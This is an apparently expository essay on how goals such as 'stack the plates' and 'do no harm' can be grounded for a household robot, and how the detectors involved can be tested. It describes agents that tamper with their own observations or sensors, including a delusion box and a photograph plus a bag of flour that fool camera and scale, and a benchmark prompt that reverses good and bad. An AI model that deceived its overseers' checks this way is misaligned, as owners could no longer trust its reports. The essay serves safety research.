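In *Model-based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2011) wanted a goal that gives an agent no reason to deceive itself. He was responding to Ring and Orseau's idea of a "delusion box" that lets an agent change its own observations. Let P be the agent's probability that the box exists, and r̄ the average reward it can earn without the box, which is below the maximum of 1. Using the box is worth at least P, because a working box always gives the maximum reward. Not using it is worth at most r̄P + (1 − P). Using the box is therefore worth more when P exceeds 1/(2 − r̄). If r̄ is 0.8, an agent that is more than 83% sure the box exists will use it.

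Hibbard's alternative has two steps. The agent first infers the most probable model of its environment from its whole history of actions and observations. It then computes utility from the states in that model:

u(h) = Σ P(z | h, q) u_q(h, z)

Here q is the model and z is a possible history of its internal states. Hibbard compares this to his concern for his dogs. They are out of sight, and he judges their happiness from his belief that they are resting in the kitchen. A film about happy dogs wouldn't satisfy him, because he would know it was a film.

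Hibbard demonstrates the idea in a tiny environment with three true-or-false variables. The agent sees two of them and earns utility by matching the third, which it has to infer. The variables follow fixed rules, except that one of them takes the wrong value 1% of the time. The agent can replace what it sees with values it chooses. Hibbard proves that it won't do so once it has learned the correct model, because it would then miss the exceptions and guess the hidden variable less accurately.

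The agent's incentive to keep observing depends on those exceptions. Hibbard acknowledges that in a perfectly predictable environment, an agent with an accurate model gains nothing from further observation. He also concedes that two examples don't prove the result for a broad class of agents. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) restates the proposal but leaves a more basic difficulty unresolved.

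That difficulty is how to connect the specification to the model. The agent learns its model after the designer has written the utility function, so the designer can't refer to the model's variables by name. In the example, the designer writes "the environment variable that is not observed" and the agent looks for something that matches. For a real agent, Hibbard suggests descriptions in text, images or sounds, and he assumes that an algorithm exists to match them to the model. If nothing matches, the agent fails or keeps searching. For the plates, that algorithm would have to find the part of the robot's model that stands for plates, which is the grounding problem again. Hibbard therefore gives a good reason to define goals over states, but he doesn't explain how the words become connected to those states.

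### Which part of the model stands for a plate?

In *The Pointers Problem*, John Wentworth argues that this matching is difficult even in principle. He treats a person as an agent with a causal model of the world. Most variables in that model are latent, meaning that the person infers them instead of observing them directly. People's values depend mostly on latent variables, such as trees, cars and other people's happiness.

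People also care about the actual values of these variables, not their own estimates. Someone may want a friend who disappeared ten years ago to be living happily, even if they never find out. But the variables are part of the person's model and may not correspond to anything real. For example, if the owner wants the plates stacked in a way that pleases a house ghost that doesn't exist, camera data can't show whether the agent has succeeded.

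An AI that uses the person's model inherits the person's mistakes, but the variables the person cares about may not exist in the AI's own, more accurate model. Wentworth's pointers problem is to work out what in the world, or in another agent's model, corresponds to the latent variables in a given model, and what it means for them to correspond.

He also explains why asking for feedback is not enough. Suppose an AI asks a person to rank several possible worlds from pictures. The person gives low ranks to worlds with visible mass graves but overlooks killings that don't appear in the pictures. The AI may conclude that the person wants atrocities to stay out of the news. People could rank the AI's possible actions instead, but they would have to predict all the effects of each action, which they often can't do.

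Plates are among the easier cases. Wentworth thinks that even an alien could recognise trees as a pattern, because examining one tree helps predict others, and the same is true of plates. The robot's model may contain nothing that corresponds to "clean enough for guests". *The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations* (2021) notes that people use "the pointers problem" for several related issues. At least two are worth separating. The robot may have no concept that matches the owner's, or it may have one that the owner doesn't know how to select.

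Eliciting latent knowledge, a problem that Christiano and colleagues at the Alignment Research Center described in a December 2021 report, mainly concerns the second. A network that accurately predicts the robot's camera images may need to represent that a photograph is covering the lens. To get the network to report this, the owner could train an extra output, called a reporter, on questions whose answers they know. But a reporter could pass this training either by translating what the network represents about the plates or by predicting what a person who saw the camera images would believe. The two methods give different answers only when the images have fooled the person, which is when the owner most needs an accurate answer.

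One line of research tries to identify a concept by the reason certain sensor readings are correlated. *Finding gliders in the game of life* (Christiano, Alignment Research Center, 2022) gives a simple example. The game of life is a grid of cells that change according to simple rules, and a glider is a small pattern that travels across the grid. If one sensor often reacts shortly after another, a glider passing both could be the reason. Christiano chose the game for its simplicity and claims that the same ideas would apply to finding "strawberry" in a model of quantum physics.

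In the kitchen, the camera and a scale under the shelf usually agree because six plates cause both readings. If the robot holds a photograph of six plates up to the camera and puts a bag of flour on the scale, the readings still agree, but for a different reason. A robot whose goal referred to the usual reason wouldn't count this as success. Building such a robot would require a reliable way to identify reasons inside a large network, and the game of life is very different from a large network.

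### More kinds of sensor

The scale is useful even without a theory of reasons. It gives the owner training examples in which the image shows a full cupboard and the shelf weighs nothing, and these rule out H₂. It also reduces accidental errors, as long as the camera's errors are independent of the scale's.

If the robot gains something from fooling both sensors, their errors are no longer independent, because it can cause both with a single plan that uses a photograph and a bag of flour. A touch sensor on the shelf would make the plan harder, but a sufficiently capable robot could fool it by placing saucers where the plates should be. *Environmental goals* similarly argues that an agent may eventually be able to interfere with any signal meant to show whether someone has interfered with the reward.

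Additional sensors still make cheating harder. For a household robot, it may be enough that faking all the readings takes more effort than putting the plates away, which could easily be the case with five sensors to fool. How well this works in practice is uncertain without experiments in which agents can tamper with several sensors.

Arbital also describes a way to use an extra signal only during training. The designer repeatedly gives the agent new and easier ways to get reward without a real apricot, and a second signal marks each of these as fake. The designer then switches off that signal and tests whether the agent has learned to avoid new opportunities to cheat in general. The agent must also get better at supplying real apricots, because otherwise an agent that had merely stopped learning would pass. Yudkowsky comments that such an agent might learn only not to interfere with its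 own reward. He would be less confident that it would keep pursuing apricots if someone else tampered with the button.

### When the robot's model of the world changes

Even a goal that refers to the right part of the agent's model can lose its meaning when the model changes. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) gives the example of an agent that must keep a region of space at a certain temperature. Its designer defined temperature by the movement of atoms, as in classical physics. The agent then switches to a quantum model in which atoms are not clearly defined objects, so its goal no longer determines which states are good.

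A goal defined over observations avoids this problem because the agent's possible sensor readings stay the same when its model changes. De Blanc rejects this solution because a reward signal is only a proxy for the changes people want in the environment, and the agent may try to manipulate the signal.

De Blanc proposes to translate the goal instead. Let U be the utility function on the states of the old model, and let φ̂ map each state of the new model to a probability distribution over old states. (De Blanc writes φ, which here already stands for the plates requirement.) The utility of a new state is the average of U over the distribution that φ̂ assigns to it. A program finds the map by searching for translations in both directions that let each model predict the other's behaviour and sensor readings as accurately as possible.

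de Blanc tested this on an agent in a corridor. The agent believes that the corridor has four positions, and its goal is to stand at the right-hand end. It can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then learns that there are five positions. In the best of ten searches, the program matched the new ends to the old ones and divided the new middle position almost equally between the two old interior positions. The agent's translated goal is still to stand at the right-hand end.

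This goal was easy to translate because the agent's sensors can identify the right-hand end. Suppose the goal had been to stand in the third of the four old positions. De Blanc's map would give the new third position a utility of about 0.5 and the fourth a utility of 1, so the agent would go to the fourth. Whether the designer would have wanted that depends on why they chose the third position, and neither model includes that reason. De Blanc calls his method ad hoc, and it would take too much computation for large models.

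A kitchen robot could face the same question without any new physics. Suppose its first model has three places for a plate: the table, the sink and the cupboard. It later discovers that the cupboard has two compartments, an upper one for dishes and a lower one for cleaning products. It had always put plates in the upper compartment, but its goal was specified only as "cupboard". Its camera can already tell the compartments apart, so better perception won't help it decide whether the lower one counts. It needs to know why the owner wants the plates put away, or it needs to ask.

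## Can "do no harm" be grounded as "the plates are stacked" can?

In all kitchens where the plates are stacked, flat round objects rest one on another between the walls of a cupboard. If the owner adds "and do no harm", the robot must also avoid harmful scenes, which have no such geometry in common. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) gives some everyday examples. A soft toy must not go on a hot stove, a person with a nut allergy must not get peanuts, and a knife should not point at anyone. No measurement of position, colour or contact separates these scenes from harmless ones. An engineer could define "harm" through words the robot has already grounded, as Harnad defined "zebra", but the definition would be a list with no obvious end.

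### Where labelled scenes run out

The owner could instead label pictures as harmful or harmless, but sometimes the pictures don't show which they are. Suppose the robot has 1,000 photographs of itself handing a guest a peanut biscuit, and 20 of the guests are allergic. If nothing in the images distinguishes those 20, a classifier is most accurate when it always answers "harmless", which is right 98% of the time but misses every case of harm. Another 1,000 photographs like these wouldn't help, because the robot needs to know about the guest's allergy.

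Harm may also appear only after someone has labelled the scene. If the robot dries the plates with a cloth that has touched raw chicken, the cupboard looks fine that evening, but the family falls ill two days later. To use the illness as a label, the robot would have to connect it to the cloth.

The right label also depends on what people want. Sermanet and colleagues describe an image of a chainsaw on a table. For the same image, cutting off a table leg with the chainsaw may be desirable for a construction robot demolishing a wooden structure, but not for a robot butler clearing the table.

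### Conditions that nobody mentions

Even the request about the plates comes with unstated conditions. The robot should break nothing, keep the kitchen door clear and leave the other dishes alone. Shah and Krasheninnikov (2019), in *Learning preferences by looking at the world*, imagine a robot waiter that earns one point for each dish it serves. It might knock over a cabinet of wine, keep serving during a power cut, or split one dish into several to earn more points. People forget to state such conditions because their homes usually satisfy them already.

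A designer could penalise every change the robot makes, but people want some changes. With this penalty, a robot that has to fetch coffee might buy it instead of making it, to avoid affecting the water and the coffee machine.

*Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov et al., 2019) infers the missing conditions from the state of the room. It assumes that a person has been acting there to get what she wants, so the state the robot finds it in is evidence of her preferences. Suppose the owner has walked past a glass vase on 30 days. If she didn't care about it, she would take the shortest route and have a 10% chance of breaking it each day, so it would survive with probability 0.9³⁰, or about 0.04. If she cares, she walks around it and it survives. A robot that starts with even odds and finds the vase intact should therefore put the probability that she cares at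 about 0.96. But if the vase stands on a high shelf that she never passes, it survives either way and the odds stay even.

The algorithm of Shah and colleagues works with a reward θ·f(s), where f(s) lists features of the state, such as the number of broken vases, and θ gives each feature a weight. It looks for the weights that make the observed state s₀ most probable:

p(s₀ | θ) = Σ p(s₋T, a₋T, …, s₀ | θ)

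The sum covers every sequence of states s and actions a by which the person could have produced s₀ in T steps. In the model, she almost always picks the best action when it is much better than the others, and picks nearly at random when the differences are small. The robot then adds the inferred reward to the one its owner specified.

The tests used small grid rooms where the specified reward left something out. The table shows whether the robot did what the person wanted. The "lost options" penalty penalizes the robot for making other states harder to reach.

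| Room | Specified reward only | Penalty for any change | Penalty for lost options | Inferred preferences added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vase on the robot's route | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Moving toy train that breaks underfoot | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Apple trees and a basket, with no stated task | No | No | No | Yes |
| Train that needs a battery, which the reward omits | No | No | No | Yes |
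| Vase far from the person's usual route | No | Yes | Yes | No |

When penalized for any change, the robot immediately broke the toy train to keep it in place. The failure in the last row has the same cause as the uninformative vase on the high shelf. When the researchers did not specify the person's starting point, the algorithm also considered routes past the vase, and the robot avoided the vase.

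These rooms were very simple, and the robot had an exact model of how each one worked. The researchers also supplied features that were already grounded, such as "number of broken vases", so the method learns which features matter to the person but not how to recognise a broken vase. *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (Lindner, Shah and colleagues, 2021) replaced the hand-written features with learned ones. Its algorithm could reproduce a specific skill in MuJoCo from a single state, although a movement skill is very different from a household's preferences.

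The method can also conflict with the owner's request. If the robot first sees the kitchen after dinner, with six plates on the table, it may infer that the owner likes them there. Shah and Krasheninnikov acknowledge that a messy room gives no reason to infer a preference for tidiness, and suggest that the robot should ideally ask about such conflicts. Other preferences leave no trace because nobody had to act on them. For example, people want oxygen in the air, but they didn't put it there. The arrangement of the kitchen also can't reveal the allergy of a guest who has never visited.

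### Protecting a person's options

Salge and Polani (2017), in *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics*, try to do without the word "harm". They doubt that a robot with a very different body and senses could share the human concept, and they note that even lawyers argue about what counts as harm. Instead, they use empowerment, which measures how much an agent's actions could affect what its own sensors register later. In information theory, this is the capacity of a channel that runs from actions to sensor readings:

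E(x) = max I(A; S′ | x) = max Σ p(a | x) p(s′ | x, a) log₂ [p(s′ | x, a) / p(s′ | x)]

Here x is the current state, a is an action and s′ is the later sensor reading. The sum runs over all actions and readings, and the maximum is over all choices of the action probabilities p(a | x). The result is in bits. If each action from state x always leads to the same reading, the result equals the base-2 logarithm of the number of different readings the actions can produce.

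Suppose the owner can step left, right or forward, or stay put. These actions have four distinguishable outcomes, so her empowerment is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. If the robot parks in front of her, stepping forward has the same outcome as staying put, and her empowerment falls to log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. If she is locked in a narrow cupboard, every action has the same outcome and her empowerment is zero.

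Salge and Polani apply the measure in three ways, each loosely matching one of Isaac Asimov's fictional laws for robots. A robot that maximises the human's empowerment tends to protect her, and one that maximises its own tends to avoid damage. They also measure the channel from the human's actions to the robot's sensors, which gives the robot a reason to stay where she can influence it.

In one simulation, a laser that is harmless to the robot blocks a person's path. The person's empowerment is highest when the robot stands in the beam, so the robot would move there, which lets the person through, even though it has no rule about lasers. The person's empowerment is low when the robot is right next to them, because it gets in their way. In a computer game, a companion character that used these measures killed enemies that were about to shoot the player.

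Empowerment measures what a person could do, regardless of what they want. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) points out that its version of the formula contains no variable for the person's goal. If the robot smashes the owner's favourite plate, she can still make the same four moves, so her empowerment in the example stays at 2 bits. A designer could count the plate among the things she can affect. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) uses a "sensor" to select the parts of the state that the agent seeks to control. But then someone has to decide which parts matter to her, which is much of what "harm" was supposed to express.

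Salge and Polani identify two further problems. The robot has to recognise people and model what they can sense and do, so "person" still needs grounding. The result also depends on how far ahead the robot looks. If it looks only a few seconds ahead, a safety gate at the top of the stairs counts only as a restriction on the toddler, and the robot has a reason to open it. Looking further ahead would include the fall, but it takes more computation and a better model of the world. Salge and Polani therefore consider the measure best suited to avoiding short-term obstruction and don't claim it is a complete account of ethical behaviour.

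### The case for words

LaCroix (2024), in *The Linguistic Dead Zone of Value-Aligned Agency, Natural and Artificial*, takes the opposite view that robust value alignment requires linguistic communication. By value alignment he means a match between an AI system's objectives and what people value.

LaCroix gives two arguments. The first concerns asymmetric information, where one party knows something the other doesn't. The owner may know that the blue plate belonged to her grandmother, while the robot sees only a blue plate. She can tell the robot about it in one sentence. The second concerns objective functions, the formulas that training optimises, which LaCroix compares to the hand-written rules of earlier AI because both are rigid. An objective function is only a stand-in for what people want, and the system has nothing else to go by when the two diverge.

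LaCroix also draws on how people align their values with each other. Parents can't fully control their children, and they pass on subtle norms to them largely through language. People can combine words freely, so they can describe a goal as precisely as they need to. They need richer language when they share less background knowledge, and a robot new to a household shares very little.

This evidence shows that language helps people align their values, but not that alignment requires it. LaCroix allows for this with a weaker conclusion, that linguistic communication is highly valuable, and accepts that simple signals are enough for simple values. Keeping out of someone's way may be such a case, since empowerment can produce it without words. The grandmother's plate better illustrates his point about language. If the plate hung in a frame on the wall, the robot might infer its importance from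 the room, but if it is in the stack with the others, someone has to tell the robot that it matters.

### A constitution for robots

Salge and Polani wrote in 2017, reasonably at the time, that robots could not follow an instruction such as "do no harm". Language models have since let robots follow such instructions to some extent. Sermanet and colleagues at Google DeepMind put a constitution, a set of written rules, at the start of a model's prompt and ask the model whether an instruction would violate it.

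The rules are also generated automatically. A vision-language model is given an ordinary picture from a home or office and proposes a dangerous change, such as adding a small child next to the robot. An image generator makes the change. The vision-language model then writes possible situations, good and bad instructions for each, and rules that would prevent the bad ones. A further step repeatedly searches for cases where a rule gives the wrong result and amends the rule.

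The same process produces most of their ASIMOV benchmark, which also includes text scenarios based on injury reports from a sample of about 100 US hospitals. The validation set has 2,273 instructions or actions, with 1,140 human labels. The whole collection has about 2.9 million, but the training set has no human labels.

The table shows how often Gemini 1.5 Pro's verdicts agreed with people's. The second column of figures gives the results when the prompt included an instruction to treat good as bad and bad as good but still follow any constitution strictly.

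| Constitution | Normal prompt | Good and bad reversed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83.6% | 33.6% |
| Asimov's Three Laws | 85.1% | 65.1% |
| 128 generated rules, amended ten times | 87.7% | 80.9% |

The paper's headline result of 84.3% is the average of the two figures in the bottom row. The model without a constitution had to answer a vaguer question, whether the instruction was undesirable, so its scores are not strictly comparable. The most informative result is that, with the normal prompt, a constitution consisting only of the words "Do no harm" scored 86.3%. That is 1.4 points below the score for the 128 rules, which run to about 300,000 characters. Three words can't contain that much guidance, so most of the model's grasp of harm must come from its earlier training on human text and images.

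Detailed rules helped much more when the prompt reversed good and bad. Sermanet and colleagues suggest that a rule such as "Do not exit the fenced area" leaves little room for the reversal because applying it doesn't require judging what is good. Like the plates requirement, this rule describes positions. Long constitutions may work partly by replacing "harm" with many smaller requirements that are easier to connect to sensor data.

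But rules also produce errors. In a live test over video, the model flagged cutting a banana as a violation of a rule protecting fragile items. It also flagged cutting an egg, under a rule against harming living things. Sermanet and colleagues don't count the second case as an error, because people disagree about using animals for food. They recommend that each household, factory or hospital edit its own constitution.

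### Knowing about harm and seeing it

Agreement on this benchmark doesn't show that a robot would notice harm in a kitchen. Sermanet and colleagues acknowledge that a model can often judge instructions, such as one to ignore a child and crush the rubbish, from the wording alone. They therefore added a smaller set where the answer depends on the image. For example, "Place finger under this" is harmless or dangerous depending on what "this" is.

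*Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) separated the two abilities more clearly with a second version of the benchmark. When GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 read a description of a scene, they picked the most likely injury from four options 92.3% of the time on average. They were less accurate about the effects of actions. The top score was 74% for judging whether an action was safe and 66% for judging how severe the remaining risk would be. They were also worse at recognising risks in video than in text, with a gap of 27% for Claude Opus 4.1 and 40% for GPT-5.

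Limits on the robot's own body were harder still. In one test, models were told of a limit, such as that their gripper was a simple clamp or that they must not lift more than 20 kilograms, and then had to point to suitable objects in a picture. They pointed to a forbidden object in 38.6% to 75% of cases. After training on only 200 examples, one of Google's robotics models violated the limits less often than any of the others, so part of the problem may be too little training on such limits.

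All these models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better. According to *ARC* (2026), a proposal for certifying robots, Google added a test called ASIMOV-Agentic when it released Gemini Robotics 2 in July 2026. *ARC* argues that such a test doesn't settle what a particular robot may do at a particular site. The survey *From bits to atoms* (2026) warns that text-based tests are only a limited guide to robot safety and that safety scores from simulation may not carry over to real robots.

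A household robot must also work out whose rules count. *Building Trustworthy Household Robots through Open-World Safety* (2026) argues that an owner's restriction, a guest's request, a warning label and a concern the model inferred may all reach the robot as language but should not carry equal authority. If the owner has said to keep the door clear, a guest's "just leave the plates there" should not override that instruction. The robot still has to determine whether the plates block the door. The paper also says the robot should not accept a safety-critical relationship as true merely because a vision-language model rates it as plausible.

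## How can anyone check that a specification is grounded?

An owner who wants to leave the robot alone in the kitchen needs to know how far to trust its report that the plates are stacked. Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, treats grounding as something to test by experiment. He asks whether a symbol tracks a particular thing in particular surroundings, rather than whether it has meaning in general.

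### Tracking across a range of environments

Armstrong gives his definition in *Bridging syntax and semantics, empirically*. A variable X inside an agent is a symbol for a variable x in the world, within a set of environments E, if and only if someone who knows X can predict x well in those environments.

One measure of this is the conditional entropy H(x | X), the uncertainty about x, in bits, that remains once one knows X. Suppose the plates are away on half of all evenings, so there is one bit of uncertainty before anyone consults the detector. If the detector is always right, no uncertainty remains. If a guest has taped a poster of a full cupboard over the shelf, the detector answers "yes" every evening and the whole bit remains. The same output is therefore a symbol for stacked plates on ordinary evenings but not on evenings with a poster. (A detector that is always wrong also leaves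 no uncertainty, because one can reverse its answers, so a tester should look at the errors as well as the entropy.)

Armstrong includes E because people who argue about whether a machine understands something often have different environments in mind. One side points to cases where the variable tracks the thing, and the other points to a case where it doesn't. For example, if a network sorts only black cats and white dogs, "cat" and "black" are equally good names for its output.

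*Syntax vs semantics: alarm better example than thermostat* (2019) compares five ways of detecting whether a person has entered an empty greenhouse:

- An alarm on the door reacts when the door breaks an electric circuit. An intruder can avoid it by climbing through a window, and the wind can set it off. Its output tracks the circuit much better than it tracks intruders.
- A heat camera works in more situations, but an intruder can spray its lens with paint, and a bear might trigger it.
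- A guard who looks in from time to time is hard to fool, though a clever adversary could manage it.
- A resourceful person with plenty of time and money can add alarms, cameras and onlookers.
- A superintelligent robot with the same assignment would be harder still to fool.

Each detector works in a much larger set of environments than the one before, but no set contains another. For example, if the intruder paints over the camera lens and then walks in through the door, the door alarm detects the intrusion but the camera doesn't. Armstrong also argues that even the superintelligence must fail in some very contrived environments, so no symbol is perfectly grounded.

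In the kitchen, the scale under the shelf is like the door alarm, the robot's camera is like the heat camera, and an owner who opens the door and lifts each plate is like the guard.

### Is tracking the same as understanding?

Armstrong takes accurate tracking under many kinds of interference as evidence of understanding, and illustrates this by comparing a thermometer with a meteorologist. A thermometer tracks the temperature of a room, but few people would say that it understands temperature. If someone leaves it in the sun or puts it in a refrigerator, its reading no longer matches the room. A motivated meteorologist would move the thermometer, correct for the error, or find another way to measure. This requires knowing how temperature relates to sunlight, refrigerators and instruments.

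The reverse doesn't hold, because the same meteorologist may make a careless guess when off duty. Armstrong adds that an agent can show understanding if it would track the thing when motivated to, or if its model predicts how the thing behaves. This matters for a robot that knows two plates are on the table but stays on its charger. Its behaviour doesn't track the owner's request, although its internal model might.

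Armstrong's reply is good enough for the owner's purpose. It won't satisfy anyone who thinks, as Harnad does, that understanding includes a feeling. It also leaves room for judgement. If a trusted colleague lies to the meteorologist about the heat, Armstrong accepts that one could call the resulting error either a lack of understanding or an ordinary mistake.

A tester can use the robot's verdict as X without explaining where meaning comes from. For a theory that does try to explain this, a reader of *Bridging syntax and semantics, empirically* raised the reasonable objection that Armstrong starts from variables and so assumes what he needs to explain. People learn to use a cup before they have a word for it, so the meaning exists before the symbol.

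In *Syntax, semantics, and symbol grounding, simplified* (2020), Armstrong argues that an observer doesn't need to know the agent's real symbols. For example, someone might feel fear and disgust together only when they are cold. An observer can treat the combination as a symbol for "cold" and use it to predict the temperature, even if the person has no such symbol. The observer should ask what an agent's symbols are grounded as, and in which contexts. The answer can change from moment to moment. One should usually trust whoever is in a room about how many people are in it. Similarly, the owner should trust the robot's report more when it has just looked into the open cupboard than when it has spent an hour on its charger.

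### An audit with several criteria

Quigley and Maynard (2026), in *On Measuring Grounding and Generalizing Grounding Problems*, also tie grounding to stated conditions, but they replace the single verdict with a profile of measurements. Before measuring anything, the tester has to fix four things, which they write as (k, t, U, P):

- k is the context, such as this kitchen with its layout, lighting and camera.
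- t is the kind of meaning. It can concern things in the world, what follows from what, or social norms.
- U is the threat model, a list of disturbances that the robot should withstand, such as dim light or a reworded request.
- P is the reference distribution, the population of situations from which the tester draws, such as kitchens that the robot has never entered.

Quigley and Maynard illustrate their criteria with the command "Pick up the red mug to the left of the bowl". The same criteria apply to the plates. (All figures in the plate examples are made up.)

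Authenticity concerns whether the robot itself connects words to the world. The weak form requires the mechanisms that make this connection to run inside the robot, and the strong form also requires the robot to have learned them. The rule that reports success at 2.4 kilograms meets only the weak form, because an engineer wrote it. If a person watches through the camera and tells the robot when to stop, the robot meets neither form. An owner may not care which form the robot meets, since a rule that an engineer wrote can be reliable.

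Preservation concerns single words. The tester asks the robot to mark a plate in an image and compares the robot's outline with the correct one. One measure of error is 1 minus the ratio of the area the outlines share to the total area they cover. If the robot marks 9,000 pixels, the plate occupies 10,000, and 8,500 are in both, the error is 1 − 8,500/10,500, or about 0.19. Words like "in" need other measures, such as how often the robot's answer matches the true relation.

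Faithfulness concerns the whole sentence and has two parts. The correlational part asks whether the robot's interpretation of "all the plates are stacked in the cupboard" matches what the owner meant. Ordinary accuracy is a measure of this. The causal part asks whether the robot gets the right result because of a mechanism M that it acquired because M improved its success. The tester can switch M off and compute

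effect of M = average of [P(success with M on) − P(success with M off)]

If the robot succeeds on 90% of evenings with its plate recogniser on and 15% with it off, the effect is 0.75. If it still succeeds on 90% with the recogniser off, it must be relying on something else, such as the fact that its test always ends after six movements. Even when the effect is large, the tester must also show that training produced M because M contributed to success. Quigley and Maynard admit that even deciding which parameters make up M is hard in a large network. They expect many audits to establish only the correlational part.

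Robustness concerns how quickly meanings change under the disturbances in U. For most scenes from P, a disturbance of size up to ε should shift the robot's interpretation by no more than a limit ω(ε), which is zero when there is no disturbance. A yes-or-no verdict about a plate can't shift slightly, so the tester could measure the share of verdicts that change. Suppose dimming the lamp by 10%, 20% and 30% changes 1%, 2% and 4% of one detector's verdicts. For another detector, the same dimming changes no verdicts at 10% or 20%, but 45% of them at 30%. With the second detector, the owner would not get the warning that the first one's gradual decline provides.

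The threat model should include only disturbances that don't change whether the specification is true, because a small change in the image can reflect a large change in the state. Taking one white plate off the stack may alter fewer pixels than a passing cloud, yet it should change the verdict.

Compositionality concerns new combinations of familiar words. Suppose the robot encountered plates in cupboards and bowls on tables during training, but never bowls in cupboards. The tester gives it 24 new combinations of this kind. If it interprets 18 correctly, its score is 0.75. Quigley and Maynard use the term "memorizer" for a robot that handles only the sentences from its training.

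The profile is more useful than one accuracy figure because it shows what to repair. A robot that confuses plates with saucers needs better examples of plates, while a robot that knows both "bowl" and "in" but fails on "bowl in the cupboard" needs help combining them. Quigley and Maynard don't say what scores are good enough, leaving that to each application. They also take human language as the model of a grounded system but present no measurements of it. Their categories aren't entirely consistent, since they list a symbolic theorem prover among the systems that pass the causal test but argue elsewhere that symbols with meanings assigned by an analyst fail it.

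The audit is also much easier to apply to "the plates are stacked" than to "do no harm". The tester can measure distances and overlaps between plates, but Quigley and Maynard concede that nobody agrees on how to measure the distance between two social meanings.

### Testing the robot in kitchens

Before testing, testers have to write down which kitchens, cameras and disturbances the test covers, and what counts as success. Before they know how the robot will judge a plate that overhangs the shelf, they should decide whether that plate passes. They should also fix the number of trials, because *Physical AI* notes that some common statistical bounds don't hold if testers stop as soon as the results look good.

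The test should use kitchens that were not in the robot's training data, because new photographs of a familiar kitchen may show the same crockery, lamp and camera position. As in training, many of the scenes that fail the specification should be near misses, such as a finished stack with one plate moved to the sink.

Next, the tester leaves the plates where they are and changes one other thing at a time, such as turning off the lamp, moving the camera ten centimetres, or hanging up a different dishcloth. If the plates are still visible, any change in the detector's verdict is an error. The tester can then combine the changes, since a detector that tolerates dim light and a moved camera separately may fail when they occur together.

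Running a test with a robot that does nothing is easy and can reveal faults in the test itself. *Closed-Loop Physics-Based Manipulation Evaluation at a Commodity Price* (2026) describes a simulated benchmark in which 5 of 200 scenarios registered a success after about 0.3 seconds, before the robot had done anything meaningful. The same five did so in every evaluation the researchers kept, so a robot that never moved would have scored 2.5%. The researchers removed these scenarios and watched a recording of every other claimed success.

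Some failures don't show in a recording, so the tester also has to inspect the kitchen by hand. Bedi (2026), in *How Visible Are Silent Manipulation Failures?*, studied such cases with a simulated two-armed robot that transferred a cube or inserted a peg. Bedi varied the objects' position, angle and friction, and for each task kept 500 attempts that the robot's own simple check had marked as successes. The simulator's record of the true positions showed that 47.6% of these cube attempts and 31.8% of these peg attempts had failed. These rates depend on the variations Bedi chose, so they don't predict how often a working robot makes such mistakes.

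Bedi then trained two more detectors on the attempts the robot had marked as successes. The table shows the share of the hidden failures in the test set that each detector caught.

| Data used | Cube | Peg |
|---|---|---|
| Movements of the arm joints | 97% | 65% |
| Final camera image | 99% | 94% |

Even the figures for joint data are optimistic, because they rely on tiny differences in speed, some around one part in a thousand. The simulator recorded these without noise, but a real robot's sensors would probably miss them. A second check is most useful when it relies on different evidence from the first. For the plates, a tester should open the cupboard, check that the stack has six plates, and press on it to feel whether it rocks. The tester should also do this for rejected attempts, or at least a random sample of them, because otherwise nobody will know how often the robot rejects a finished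 stack.

Finally, a tester should deliberately look for false positives. They might put saucers among the plates, lean a plate against the wall, hang a mirror behind five plates, or hold a photograph before the camera. A program can search through simulated kitchens in the same way, and the robot can practise getting a "yes" from a copy of the detector. The tester should report these results separately from the random scenes, because finding three false positives in a day doesn't show how often they occur in ordinary kitchens.

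The results should include separate error rates for failures that the detector accepts and successes that it rejects. *Robometer* (2026) reports that the model VLAC caught many failures but also flagged many successful attempts, while GPT-5 mini rarely raised a false alarm but missed many failures. Readers also have to check which outcome a paper calls "positive". In *Robometer* it is a detected failure, so a false positive is a successful attempt flagged as a failure, whereas for a success detector it is a failure accepted as a success.

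### How much can a clean test establish?

Suppose the detector correctly rejects all 300 failing scenes. If its true false-positive rate is p and the scenes are independent, the probability of this result is

(1 − p)³⁰⁰

This equals 5% when p is about 0.00994. The tester can therefore claim with 95% confidence that the false-positive rate is at most about 1%. One false positive among the 300 would raise this limit to about 1.6%. To show that the rate is at most 0.1%, the tester would need about 3,000 failing scenes without an error.

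Published tests are often smaller than this. *TOPReward* (2026) evaluates success detection on 279 robot attempts, of which 129 are failures. Even if a detector correctly rejected all 129, and the failures were independent, its false-positive rate could still be as high as 2.3%. For the 30 staged household failures in FailBench, the limit would be 9.5%. Claims about the robot's own success rate are uncertain for the same reason. Using a slightly stricter convention, *Physical AI* calculates that a robot with 20 successes in 20 trials may have a true success rate as low as 83.2%.

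The calculation also assumes independent scenes, which are hard to get. *Physical AI* points out that robot trials can share a set-up or an operator, or follow one another without a break. Suppose the tester takes 30 photographs in each of ten kitchens, and the detector's errors depend entirely on the kitchen. The 300 photographs then count as only ten independent tests, and the limit rises from 1% to 26%. The limit also does not apply to kinds of kitchen missing from the population the tester sampled.

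Even an accurate detector can be wrong about many of the attempts it accepts if the robot rarely succeeds. Suppose the robot succeeds in 10% of 1,000 attempts, and the detector accepts 95% of the successes and 2% of the failures.

| | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plates really stacked | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Plates not stacked | 18 | 882 | 900 |
| Total | 113 | 887 | 1,000 |

Of the 113 accepted attempts, 95 are real successes, or about 84%. With the same detector, that share would be about 98% if the robot succeeded half the time and about 32% if it succeeded 1% of the time. If the robot succeeds in 10% of its attempts, an owner who wants a "yes" to be right at least 95% of the time needs a detector with a false-positive rate of at most about 0.56%. Demonstrating that rate would require testing the detector on roughly 540 independent failing scenes without an error.

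These figures describe a robot that doesn't adapt to the detector. Now let it try 100 different wrong arrangements, each with an independent 2% chance of acceptance. The chance that the detector accepts at least one is

1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.87

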